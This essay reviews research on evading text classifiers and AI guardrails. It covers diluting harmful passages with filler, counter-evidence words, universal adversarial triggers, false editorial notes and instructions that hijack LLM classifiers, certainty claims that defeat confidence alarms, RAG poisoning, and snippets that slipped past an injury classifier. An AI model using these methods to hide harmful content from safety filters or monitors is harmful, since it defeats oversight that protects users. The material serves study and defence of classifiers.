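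Webb and colleagues retrained the filter on a collection that was half ordinary and half camouflaged messages, and labelled every camouflaged message as spam. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, this improved accuracy on camouflaged messages. The labelling also commits the filter to the "any" rule, so an email counts as spam even when two thirds of it is a genuine letter. In his 2008 dissertation, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information*, Webb still describes spammers and their recipients as stuck in an arms race. He proposes escaping it by weighting spam features and legitimate features differently, and by using evidence other than words, such as the links in a message.

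### From spam filters to guardrails

In an additive filter, a word with a weight of zero has no effect however often the spammer repeats it, which is why the choice of words mattered so much to Lowd and Meek. In a classifier that averages, or that divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, even neutral text can hide a bad passage by reducing its share of the average or the attention.

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues measured this in current guardrails. They took their target passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks, whose average text lengths range from about 8 to 270 words. They drew the filler from 500,000 Wikipedia articles, screened each piece on its own with a set of guardrails, and discarded any piece that even one guardrail marked unsafe. They built inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, with the target at the start, at the end or at one of three points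 between. Of the 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage and the rest contained a safe one.

The table shows recall on the unsafe inputs at five of the lengths.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
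| LlamaGuard3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Mean of 13 models | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |

The study lists 15 configurations of 13 models. Two versions of Qwen3Guard have a middle category, "controversial", and each appears twice, in a strict setting that counts this category as unsafe and a loose setting that counts it as safe. The paper's headline averages, 76% and 25%, match the averages for the 13 models when only the strict settings are included. Across all 15 configurations, the averages are 73% and 23%.

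Mean recall eventually drops by 51 points, and 31 of those are lost by 4,096 words, roughly the length of a long magazine article. By that length, seven of the 15 configurations have lost at least half of the recall they had at 256 words, and another five do so by 32,768 words. The other three, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, PolyGuard and GuardReasoner, never lose half, though GuardReasoner comes very close. The amount of filler needed to hide a passage therefore depends on the guardrail. Between 256 and 4,096 words, WildGuard's recall falls from 86% to 14%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's falls only from 84% to 81%.

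Chen and colleagues write that recall falls monotonically in every configuration, but their table has three exceptions. NemotronGuardV2's recall recovers from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768. NemotronGuardV3 gains about 3 points between the last two lengths, and LlamaGuard4 gains 0.3. Average recall across models does fall with each increase in length.

### What happened to the safe inputs

The paper describes performance on safe inputs as flat, with an average change of −1.3 points, but this average combines increases and decreases. The false-positive rate fell in 11 of the 15 configurations as the inputs grew. For example, the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 21.5% of safe inputs at 256 words but only 4.8% at 32,768, while its recall fell from 85% to 18%. The added text made it less likely to flag any input, safe or harmful. An averaging rule would have the same effect,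 because filler pulls both harmful passages and suspicious but harmless ones towards "safe". A lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the missed targets in such models.

In the other four configurations, the false-positive rate rose for a different reason. At 32,768 words, between 6.5% and 40% of these models' answers did not follow the required format. The researchers scored every such unreadable answer as wrong, so it counted as a false alarm on a safe input and as a miss on an unsafe one. WildGuard, with 40% unreadable answers, therefore didn't necessarily judge all the harmful texts safe. An operator who treated unreadable answers as flags would catch more of the harmful texts but also get more false alarms.

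### Length or share?

Adding filler around a fixed target makes the input longer and the target's share of it smaller. A 100-word target makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. The drop in recall could come from the smaller share, or guardrails might handle long inputs badly, particularly since their developers train them almost entirely on short ones.

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues built inputs containing only copies of the target passage. Average recall fell 18 points, from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768 words, compared with 51 points when the rest of the input was Wikipedia text. They conclude that dilution is the main cause of the drop and that length has a smaller effect.

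The comparison supports the importance of dilution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because repeating the target adds evidence as well as words. At 32,768 words, a 100-word target appears about 327 times. If a guardrail had a 1% chance of detecting each copy, and the chances were independent, it would detect at least one copy in 96% of inputs. The chances are far from independent in practice, but the extra copies could still offset some of the damage from length, in which case the estimate of 18 points is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a guardrail may handle a request repeated 327 times badly just because the text is so odd.

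No experiment can lengthen an input around a single target of fixed size without reducing the target's share of it. However, another of the paper's test sets gives some independent evidence about length. It uses many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that places a long series of harmful example exchanges before the harmful request. Nothing harmless dilutes the request, but the average recall of six guardrails fell from 93% on the shortest inputs to 39% on the longest, which run to about 58,000 words. Part of this drop came from unreadable answers rather than poor judgement. One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard, gave unreadable answers to 88% of these inputs, apparently because it imitated the examples, but one guardrail out of six can account for at most 17 points of the 54-point drop. Long inputs can evidently defeat guardrails even without harmless filler, at least at lengths beyond those in the main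 experiment.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues propose that filler changes the verdict in three steps. They measured each step at the final token of the input in six guardrails.

The chain starts with the final token's attention. As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the fraction of that attention that went to the target fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1, depending on the model, while the target's share of the words fell by a factor of 128. If attention had been spread evenly over the text, the target's fraction would have fallen far more, so the guardrails do pick out the target to some degree, though not well enough to keep that fraction from falling. When copies of the target filled the input, the target's fraction rose with length.

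The next step is the margin, the number for "unsafe" minus the number for "safe". Its sign determines the last step, the verdict, and the guardrail flags the input if the margin is positive. In all six models, the margins on unsafe inputs with filler shifted downwards between the shortest and the longest inputs, and in several models many of them fell below zero. The margins showed no general decline with repeated targets, so some of the 18-point loss under repetition may come from unreadable answers or from the models outside this group of six.

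To check whether the steps were linked, the researchers averaged the results for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths, giving 48 data points. After they adjusted for length, attention to the target still correlated with the margin (0.65), and the margin with recall (0.83). They describe these correlations as consistent with a causal link, but not as proof of one. The evidence is limited because much of the variation that remains after adjusting for length is likely to be between models, and a guardrail that attends more to targets may have higher recall for an unrelated reason, such as better training data. The eight points from each model also aren't independent.

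### Testing the chain by intervention

Two experiments changed the guardrails' attention directly. The more informative one used inputs of at least 8,192 words and restricted which tokens each guardrail could attend to. The six guardrails caught 47.8% of the targets when they could attend to the whole input, and 70.2% when the filler was masked, leaving only the target and the fixed instructions. This tests dilution better than repeating the target does, because the target occurs only once.

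Removing filler also shortens the text the guardrail has to process, which could explain the improvement by itself. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the guardrail could attend to an equally small amount of filler instead of the target. Recall dropped to 24.0%, so the improvement depended on keeping the target. But 24% is high for inputs whose harmful part the guardrail supposedly couldn't attend to, and the paper doesn't explain why. The guardrails may flag harmless fragments when so much of the input is masked. Depending on where the mask applied, the remaining filler tokens could also have carried information from a target earlier in the text. In either case, some of the detections behind the 47.8% recall in the unmasked condition may be correct for the wrong reason. That baseline is also higher than the main results imply for these models and lengths, so the differences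 between conditions are more informative than the levels.

The other experiment concerned individual attention heads. Depending on the model, the 5% of heads that attend most to the target account for 28% to 52% of all attention to it. Mostly the same heads already stand out in the language models from which developers built the guardrails, and training on safety data seems to strengthen them. Chen and colleagues chose the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the target over the filler and multiplied their attention to the target by 2, 4 or 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points.

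These heads therefore contribute to the classification, but an eightfold increase recovers less than a third of what masking the filler does. Dilution probably also acts through the other heads, or at tokens before the last one, which this intervention does not change.

### Position and type of filler

The same amount of filler hides a target better when the filler is split between both sides of it. Recall was higher for targets at the beginning or end of a prompt than for those in between, by about 7 points in 256-word prompts and 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. In a language model's responses, targets were easiest to detect at the beginning, and the end had no such advantage. The end's advantage also shrank in the longest prompts, where recall for targets there dropped from 55% to 31% as the length doubled to 32,768 words. A plain average over tokens would give the same score wherever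 the target was. Since recall depended on position, the target's share of the text can't by itself predict whether a guardrail will catch it.

Chen and colleagues found that filler on the same topic as the target hid it slightly less well than random filler did, with recall between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher at every length. They suggest that related text keeps the guardrail's internal signs of risk active. A simpler possibility is that an article about poisons is itself slightly suspicious and adds a little evidence of harm, even though each piece of it passed the screening.

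The researchers also put 800 of the targets into three other kinds of filler and tested the same six guardrails. With real chatbot conversations, recall fell from 69% at 256 words to 27% at 32,768. With Chinese Wikipedia it fell from 72% to 39%, and with computer code from 84% to 49%. The targets were the same, so the type of filler changed recall by up to 22 points at the greatest length. Conversation hid the targets best, perhaps because its style is closest to theirs and an English request stands out more in code.

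### Do other measurements agree?

Other work from 2026 also found that harmless text can hide harmful requests, but the amount needed varied. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment, appending eight sentences reduced an averaging probe's recall to 6%. It took far more filler to hide a passage from most of the guardrails. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with mean or attention pooling missed most attacks in long prompts. Both studies tested small probes with known pooling rules, so their results support the explanation more than they support any particular figure for guardrails.

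The design of Ghorbanpour and Fraser is closer in one respect, because they tested complete language models and set the harmful share, between 5% and 50%, separately from the length of the prompt. They did not repeat a single target, but a longer prompt with the same share still contains more harmful sentences, so the evidence again grows with length. Their lowest share is also much higher than the share in the most diluted inputs in Chen and colleagues' study. In a 32,768-word text, 5% would be more than 1,600 harmful words, while Chen and colleagues' recall figures of roughly one in three come from targets that make up less than 0.5% of the input.

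## What happens when the added passages are written to mislead?

An encyclopedia paragraph about bridges can hide an abusive comment only by diluting its effect on the average score. In the worked example, bringing the average down to the threshold took three such filler passages, but a single passage scoring −6 would be enough. That passage would contain counter-evidence, which is content the classifier has learned to associate with the opposite label. The good words that Lowd and Meek added to spam worked this way.

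Some classifiers are language models that answer a question about the text, such as which topic it belongs to. An added passage can also act as an instruction to these models. It might tell the model which answer to give, or falsely claim that someone has already decided the answer. An instruction can change how the model treats the rest of the input, so no fixed score describes its effect.

A test of misleading passages is fair only if the added text leaves the correct answer unchanged. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) argue in *All You Need is "Love"* that hate speech usually meets this condition, because harmless additions may leave a hateful text just as hateful, as under the "any" rule. However, a paragraph of added praise could reasonably change a film review's overall verdict.

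### Sentences that resemble the answer

Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, such as the one about the quarterback Jeff Dean, are a very pure form of counter-evidence. For their main test, Jia and Liang prepared up to five such sentences per question, tried each on the program, and kept the one that led to the worst answer. Average F1 across sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36. In the four programs they studied most closely, F1 fell from about 76 to 31 with the worst sentence and to 43 with one picked at random. Picking a sentence at random, which requires no access to the program, therefore caused nearly three quarters of the damage.

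Jia and Liang found that when a program's answer went from right to wrong after a sentence was added, the new answer came from that sentence in 96.6% of cases. This indicates that the sentence misled the program, because the wrong answers should have come from all over the paragraph if the sentence had merely diluted it. For people, the figure was only 27.3%, so most of their errors were probably ordinary slips.

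The researchers also used an automated search to assemble ten-word strings with no regard for grammar. These strings did more damage than the sentences, lowering the four programs' average F1 to 7. Strings fitted to one program lowered its F1 to 5, but the other three still scored between 46 and 61 on the same inputs. The grammatical sentences carried over to other programs much better. Retraining one program on distractor sentences helped little once the researchers changed the false answers and moved the distractor to the front.

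### Friendly words after hate speech

Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate-speech detectors by adding between 10 and 50 random words to the end of each hateful text. They took the words from a list of common English words or from the harmless texts in the detector's training data. For five of the detectors, the table gives F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector and training data | No added words | Common English words | Words from harmless training texts |
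|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, the same tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression on words, tweets in three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

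The effects of dilution and counter-evidence are hard to separate here. The tweets average 20 words, so the additions reduced the hateful part of a typical tweet to between 67% and 29% of the text. But the last detector's results hardly changed when just as many words were added. Its training tweets were labelled hateful, offensive or ordinary, and most of the non-hateful ones were offensive. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that everyday words rarely indicate offensive speech, so adding them did little to support a verdict of "offensive". What counts as counter-evidence therefore depends on the classes in the training data.

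The paper takes its title from a more striking result. Removing the spaces from a hateful message and adding one friendly word at the end brought F1 to 0.01 or less for all five word-based detectors. Without spaces, the message became one long unknown word, so the friendly word was the only one the detectors could recognise. Google's Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored nine insulting sentences at 0.88 or more before the same two changes and at 0.37 or less after them. These results don't show what the friendly word would do on its own.

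Added words can also raise a score. When the researchers inserted a swear word into "You are great", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82.

### Short sequences that work on almost any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences that would mislead a classifier when placed in front of any input, unlike a distractor sentence, which has to fit its question. They had full access to the classifier during the search, but anyone can reuse a finished sequence without it. In a test on film reviews, they excluded opinion words so that the sequence would not change the review's real verdict. One three-word sequence lowered accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another lowered accuracy on unfavourable reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

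Wallace and colleagues also tested models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding one word reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 2% in all three models, including one that hadn't been used to search for the words. Some of the words were negations, which can change what a sentence means, but an unrelated noun lowered accuracy about as much. When the sentences contradicted each other, the added words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues connect the effective words to known biases in the training data, so these sequences seem to be an extreme form of Lowd and Meek's good words.

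Newer classifiers can also be misled. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the review test on a small transformer, and adding five tokens lowered accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) attacked language models that grade summaries and chat replies. Short phrases they developed on a model with 3 billion parameters also led larger models, including ChatGPT, to give the top grade regardless of the text's quality. Models that compared two texts were harder to mislead than models that graded one at a time.

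In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, however, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that sequences meant to make chat models answer harmful requests transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. Models trained on preferences between answers resisted even sequences made specifically for them, while models fine-tuned on example answers were highly susceptible. These tests measured whether a model refuses, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

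Many of the early sequences were gibberish that a reader would notice, but misleading text can also look normal. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced natural-sounding sequences that misled classifiers. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) tested classifiers on social media posts that combine a picture and text. A language model that had been rewarded in training for causing errors wrote extra text around keywords from both. Performance fell by 23.3% on posts about disasters and by 22.5% on posts classified by sentiment. Text added without the aim of causing errors, such as automatic captions of the picture, reduced performance less.

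### Instructions to the classifier

*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions in news classification, using 200 articles that a system had to file under world news, sports, business, or science and technology. For each article, the researchers chose one of the three wrong topics at random and added text naming it. They wrote this text in five styles, including a command to disregard earlier instructions, a false note about an editorial decision, and a label formatted as data. They tested each style in three positions (before the article, after it, and in a separate field for notes), which gave fifteen altered versions of every article.

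The researchers call it a hijack when the system changes its answer to the topic named in the added text. They tested five systems. Gpt-6-luna is a commercial OpenAI model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, and open-bosun is a small open model built for the same purpose. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models, which had to reply with the letter of one option. The fifth is an inference encoder, which doesn't follow instructions but scores how well a statement about the topic follows from the text. None of the prompts warned the systems to ignore instructions inside the article, so the rates below may not apply to products that include such a warning.

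| System | All fifteen versions | False editorial note after the article | The same note with a claim of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-bosun | 54% | 86% | 95% |
| Inference encoder | 30% | 49% | 62% |
| Gpt-6-luna | 24% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 18% | 21% | 79% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15% | 27% | 90% |

The last two columns come from a second set of 200 articles. The first pools all styles and placements, so it doesn't show which placement works best, but other runs give some indication. Averaged over the three placements, the false note hijacked between 16% and 84% of inputs, depending on the system. Every system's average was lower than its rate with the note after the article, though that rate was measured on different articles. When the researchers searched for the most effective text for each system, the best text they found went after the article for three systems and in the notes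 field for two.

The inference encoder's 30% is surprising because the model can't follow instructions. It treats a sentence stating that the article is world news as part of the text, and that sentence supports the statement that the topic is world news. The note therefore works as evidence for the wrong topic, and it may work partly that way in the language models too. They did not simply follow commands, since a text combining a command to ignore earlier instructions with a demand for complete certainty hijacked gpt-6-luna on only 2% of inputs and Kimi-K3 on 4%. The false note hijacked them on 50% and 21% in the same run. Developers may have trained these models to resist blunt commands, whereas a false statement about the article resembles the information they are supposed to use.

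### Why low confidence doesn't stop most hijacks

Low confidence might be a useful warning sign, because a program that uses such a classifier receives the probabilities even though it has no information about which answer an attacker wants. In one of the study's examples, gpt-6-luna classified a sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00. After the researchers added the false note, it classified the article as world news with a probability of 0.80.

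Confidence separates hijacked answers from answers to unaltered articles well in four of the five systems. Yao and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen answer to an unaltered article. The four systems scored 0.86 to 0.90, while open-bosun scored only 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A working alarm needs a threshold as well as a ranking. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of answers to 100 separate, unaltered articles would raise an alarm. At that threshold, the alarm missed 67% of the hijacks caused by the false note in gpt-6-luna, 51% in Kimi-K3 and 70% in Qwen3.8-Flash.

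Both results can be true, as in this invented example. Suppose 90 of 100 answers to unaltered articles have a probability of 0.99, the other ten have probabilities between 0.55 and 0.75, and every hijacked answer has a probability of 0.80. Each hijacked answer is less confident than 90% of the normal answers, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms must fall among the ten uncertain answers, below 0.75, so every hijacked answer passes. In the experiment, the three systems' thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.70.

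An attacker who expects such an alarm can evade it. The researchers added one handwritten sentence to the false note, saying that the label was certain and should be given full probability. The three systems then gave the false answer on 99% to 100% of inputs, typically with a probability of 0.96 or more, and the alarm missed 99% to 100% of these hijacks. The AUROC was still 0.70 to 0.79 because most normal answers had even higher confidence. Asking a second model did not help, since it chose the same false topic in at least 99% of these cases.

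The miss rates for the plain false note are imprecise. Yao and colleagues had not planned this measure in advance, and when they resampled the articles, the results ranged from 21% to 100%. The near-total failure against the extended note is much more certain. The ranking also depends on the task. When the systems did the harder task of sorting Yahoo Answers questions into easily confused categories, low confidence had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.75. The systems got about a quarter of the unaltered questions wrong, and a hijacked answer stands out less when normal answers are uncertain too.

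The study tested classifiers on news topics, which are very different from abuse or weapons, and it included no dedicated safety classifiers. It cites a test on open guardrails by Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in which an alarm that sent 5% of normal traffic for review reduced the share of successful attacks only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

### Do several misleading passages add up?

A text may contain several misleading passages, added by one attacker or, in a long thread, by different people. In a classifier that sums evidence, each passage shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, so the combined effect is easy to predict by adding the shifts.

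If a spam email has log-odds of 6 and each of three friendly paragraphs contributes −2.5, the log-odds fall to 3.5, then 1, then −1.5. The score between 0 and 1 falls from 0.998 to 0.97, 0.73 and 0.18. The first paragraph appears almost useless and the third decisive, even though all three contribute equally. Scores and verdicts can therefore be misleading about how passages combine, so it is better to compare log-odds.

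The predicted effect is different under other pooling rules. With mean pooling, the document's score levels off at the misleading passages' own average as more are added, just as it does with filler. Low-scoring passages have no effect under max pooling.

Passages can also support different wrong answers. Imagine a news classifier that gives a sports article 5 points for sports and 0 for each of the other three topics, then turns the points into probabilities with a softmax. A false note adds 6 points to the topic it names. One note naming world news gives that topic 73% and leaves sports with 27%. Adding a second note that names business lowers world news to 42%, but business also gets 42%, and sports falls further to 16%.

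To test whether two passages a and b add up on a text x, a researcher would need the log-odds, z, of four versions:

I = z(x + a + b) − z(x + a) − z(x + b) + z(x)

The result is zero if the effects add. If each passage lowers z by itself, a positive I means the effects overlap or partly cancel, and a negative I means the passages reinforce each other.

No published experiment seems to have tested how a text classifier responds when separately written misleading passages are added to its input. The closest results are for longer or repeated additions, or for other kinds of systems.

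In Wallace and colleagues' film-review test, accuracy on favourable reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with one added word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. If the classifier's margins follow a bell curve and every word shifts them as far as the first one did, three words should leave accuracy below 1%. The actual decline was much slower, which suggests that later words have less effect. This evidence is weak, because the margins may not follow a bell curve, the same word may affect different reviews differently, and the search for misleading words may have missed more effective long sequences.

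Instruction-following models can also depart from addition in the other direction, so that passages have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The claim of certainty in the table's last column mentions no topic. In a sum of word weights, it would contribute about the same small amount with or without the false note before it. In Kimi-K3, adding it raised the hijack rate from 27% to 90%. The researchers didn't test the claim without the note, but alone it could hardly have steered the model towards a particular topic, so its effect evidently depends on the note.

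Naming the false topic again in the extended note made the attack somewhat less effective against the inference encoder and open-bosun, whereas an additive classifier would have counted the name twice. The other three systems showed no detectable change, but nearly every attack on them was already succeeding, so there was little room for one.

Another experiment is even harder to explain with fixed word weights. Yao and colleagues varied the probability requested for the false topic in the added text from 0.5 to 1.0. Among articles hijacked at every value, the returned probability rose with the requested one in all three systems, although only 16 articles met this condition for Kimi-K3. The models were using the number as an instruction about their output, so there is no obvious way to add the effects of two passages with different requested numbers.

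Conflicting instructions may produce erratic results. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a language model that was told to follow a procedure in a document but never to produce a certain string, which the procedure would produce. In six nearly identical versions of this test, the model followed one instruction four times and the other twice. Its training had included no rule for which instruction should take priority. Six trials with a text-generating model can't establish a general pattern, but they show that small changes in wording may decide which instruction the model follows.

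Rival attacks can weaken each other in question-answering systems that retrieve documents and then answer from them. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) planted documents from two attackers at once. One method, ContentPoison, succeeded 36% of the time alone but only 10% of the time against CorpusPoison. Another, GASLITE, stayed dominant whichever attacker went first, because its documents usually ranked highest in the search results. Attackers in such a system compete for those ranks before the language model processes anything. A classifier that takes in its whole input has no retrieval stage, so two misleading passages would both reach it.

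## How does a classifier judge text from a genre it was not trained on?

When somebody forwards a knitting pattern to an office inbox, the email filter has to classify it despite never having processed a similar text. The pattern is out of genre rather than adversarial, since nobody chose its words to mislead the filter.

### Every input gets a score

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum z for any text, and the sigmoid function σ turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The calculation does not check whether the text resembles the training examples. A classifier with several classes has the same problem, because its probabilities must sum to one. A news classifier that receives a knitting pattern has to divide the full probability among world news, sports, business and science.

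The resulting score can be very confident. Jurafsky and Martin's film-review model has a constant of 0.1 and adds 0.7 times the natural logarithm of the number of words. Suppose the input is a 5,000-word server log containing none of the other features the model counts. Then

z = 0.1 + 0.7 × ln 5,000 ≈ 6.1

and the score is 0.998. The model classifies the log as a favourable review, with far more confidence than it had in the real review, which scored 0.70. A weight on length may do little harm among texts as long as ordinary reviews, but the formula applies it at any length.

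Confidence here means how far z is from the decision boundary, not how much training data was near z. The two tend to go together for familiar text, because training corrects confident mistakes on the examples it covers. The classifier was not trained on server logs, so training has not corrected any confident mistakes it makes on them.

Unfamiliar text can also leave a classifier with almost no evidence. In a model that counts words, a word that never occurred in training has no weight. Gröndahl and colleagues exploited this by removing the spaces from hateful messages. Transformers split unknown words into known fragments, so they always have some evidence, but their last step is typically a weighted sum too. The score for an unfamiliar text may be high, low or middling, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the text was unfamiliar.

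### A new genre or a new meaning of the label

If x is a text and y its correct label, the probability of meeting the pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

A new genre changes P(x), the kinds of text the classifier receives, but not the labelling rule, P(y | x). Researchers call this covariate shift. For example, if someone trains an injury filter on adventure stories and then runs it on hospital letters, the input text is different, but a broken hip counts as an injury in both.

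In concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes. Suppose the filter still receives adventure stories, but its operator now wants to catch only graphic violence. A scene in which a girl meets her dead father's ghost used to count because it reveals a death, but it no longer counts. Training the filter on more stories with the old labels wouldn't help. If the genre had changed to hospital letters and the rule had stayed the same, training on letters labelled under that rule would help.

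When a classifier relies on single words, a change of genre can change how well those words predict the label. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut for finding violent story passages. The word "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if a weapon such as a sword also appeared and no food word such as "bread" did. In a cookbook, "sliced" would be almost no evidence of injury.

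### The injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system that could continue a story without injuring any of the characters. Injuring a character stood in for more serious failures that future AI systems must avoid. A language model received three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier scored the result, and if the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the new sentence and tried another. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and the new sentence either introduced it or revealed that it was worse than the earlier text suggested. Illness and death also counted.

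The initial training set contained 166,210 such four-sentence snippets, about 10% of them injurious. The first three sentences of each came from a large archive of fan fiction, and a language model wrote the fourth. The team had trained that model on only the first part of the archive, in alphabetical order, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were overrepresented. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan suggested that injuries in *Alice in Wonderland* stories might look quite different. Ziegler agreed that the tests might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

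After training a first classifier, the team attacked it in three rounds. In each round, they collected texts that the current classifier wrongly accepted or nearly accepted, asked people to label them, and trained a new classifier on all the data gathered so far.

In the first round, hired contractors wrote injurious snippets and watched the score as they typed. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%. This round produced 1,492 training examples. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets, which added 12,514 more. For the last round, the researchers built a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking any word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Contractors had to choose replacements that kept the injury. This round added 4,904 examples.

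The final system let a sentence through only if the classifier put the chance of an injury below a threshold much stricter than 5%. The team chose the lowest thresholds, between 0.17% and 0.21%, at which human raters still found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This does little harm when a program can write another sentence, but an email filter with the same false-positive rate would block about a quarter of legitimate mail. Ziegler told Filan that he expected such caution to be a bigger problem even in writing tasks if the text had to reach a particular outcome.

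A threshold this strict protects against texts the classifier is unsure about, including unfamiliar ones. To get a description of an injury past it, an attacker has to find one that the classifier confidently misjudges.

### How much the training helped

The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary fan fiction before any of the attacks. The first version missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of 100,033. The last version, after three rounds of extra training, also missed two.

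The researchers then timed contractors as they searched for new failures. The table gives the average time per failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The training doubled the time needed to find each failure to 26 minutes, but one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Recall of 99.9% on familiar text is therefore very little evidence of how the classifier will judge text that someone has searched for to make it fail.

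The failures found in the last classifier may have been slightly milder. A researcher who didn't know which classifier each snippet had fooled rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier, and the average fell from 6 to 4.6 out of 10. With so few snippets, the margins of error overlap. Some of these texts were also hard for people, as pairs of labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

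Ziegler later wrote, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022), that the team had not produced an adversarially robust classifier and that he regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. A follow-up result showed that with a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, the final classifier would have called more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The extra training had pushed many scores above the 0.2% threshold without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries.

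The post offers a likely explanation, that the classifier learned features typical of the contractors' rewrites and gave higher scores to any text that had them. The rewrites were almost a small genre, full of slightly wrong word choices. About 62% of the rewrites in the training set were injurious, compared with 10% of the original snippets, so the odds of an injury were about 15 times higher for a rewrite. If the classifier only multiplied its odds by 15 whenever it detected these features, a score of 0.1% would rise to about 1.5%, well above the threshold.

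This explanation fits the results, but the team didn't test it directly. A direct test would use the same tool to rewrite harmless texts until they had the same odd style. If the last classifier rejected those texts much more often than the first did, it would have learned to reject text because of its style.

### Which wording changed the genre?

Ziegler and colleagues give examples of snippets that got past their classifiers, and dmz adds another. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, describes the tactics its people found. The table groups some of these by whether the text falls outside the genre of the training data.

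| How the text conveys the injury | Example | Change of genre? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition for safety fails | Jackie must press a button in time or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out | No |
| A prearranged signal | John promises to text about the weather if he wounds a man, and later he texts that snow is coming | No |
| A remark about the past | After cutting a throat, a woman tells her friend, "you made it look so damned easy yesterday" | No |
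| Poetic description | "wine-colored wetness exiting his body" | Partly; the style changes, but it is still fiction |
| A plain statement followed by military jargon | A man's eyes explode and he dies, after snapping out a list of patrol vehicles and secret movements | Yes |

The first three are written as ordinary fiction, and the reader has to draw an inference. A larger classifier trained on the same stories might handle them, since the difficulty is in understanding the plot. According to Surge AI, simpler tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed.

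The contractors had little reason to write outside the genre. Their instructions were to make the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to write borderline cases. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of tactics and that other kinds of attack would probably work.

The researchers themselves found the classifier's most blatant failures. One example, which took about 40 minutes to find, opens with three sentences of tender conversation about flowers and a garden. The fourth sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and ends in a list of boats, spying and defences. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. In an earlier example with almost the same opening, a man's heart explodes before he recommends camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

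Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* quotes two passages that mix injury with advertising. In one, a brick kills a man whose last vows are a notice about video game releases and early tickets. The other begins by promoting a music track and ends with a pair of eyes exploding. To measure how much the advertising changed a score, someone would have to score the same sentences without it.

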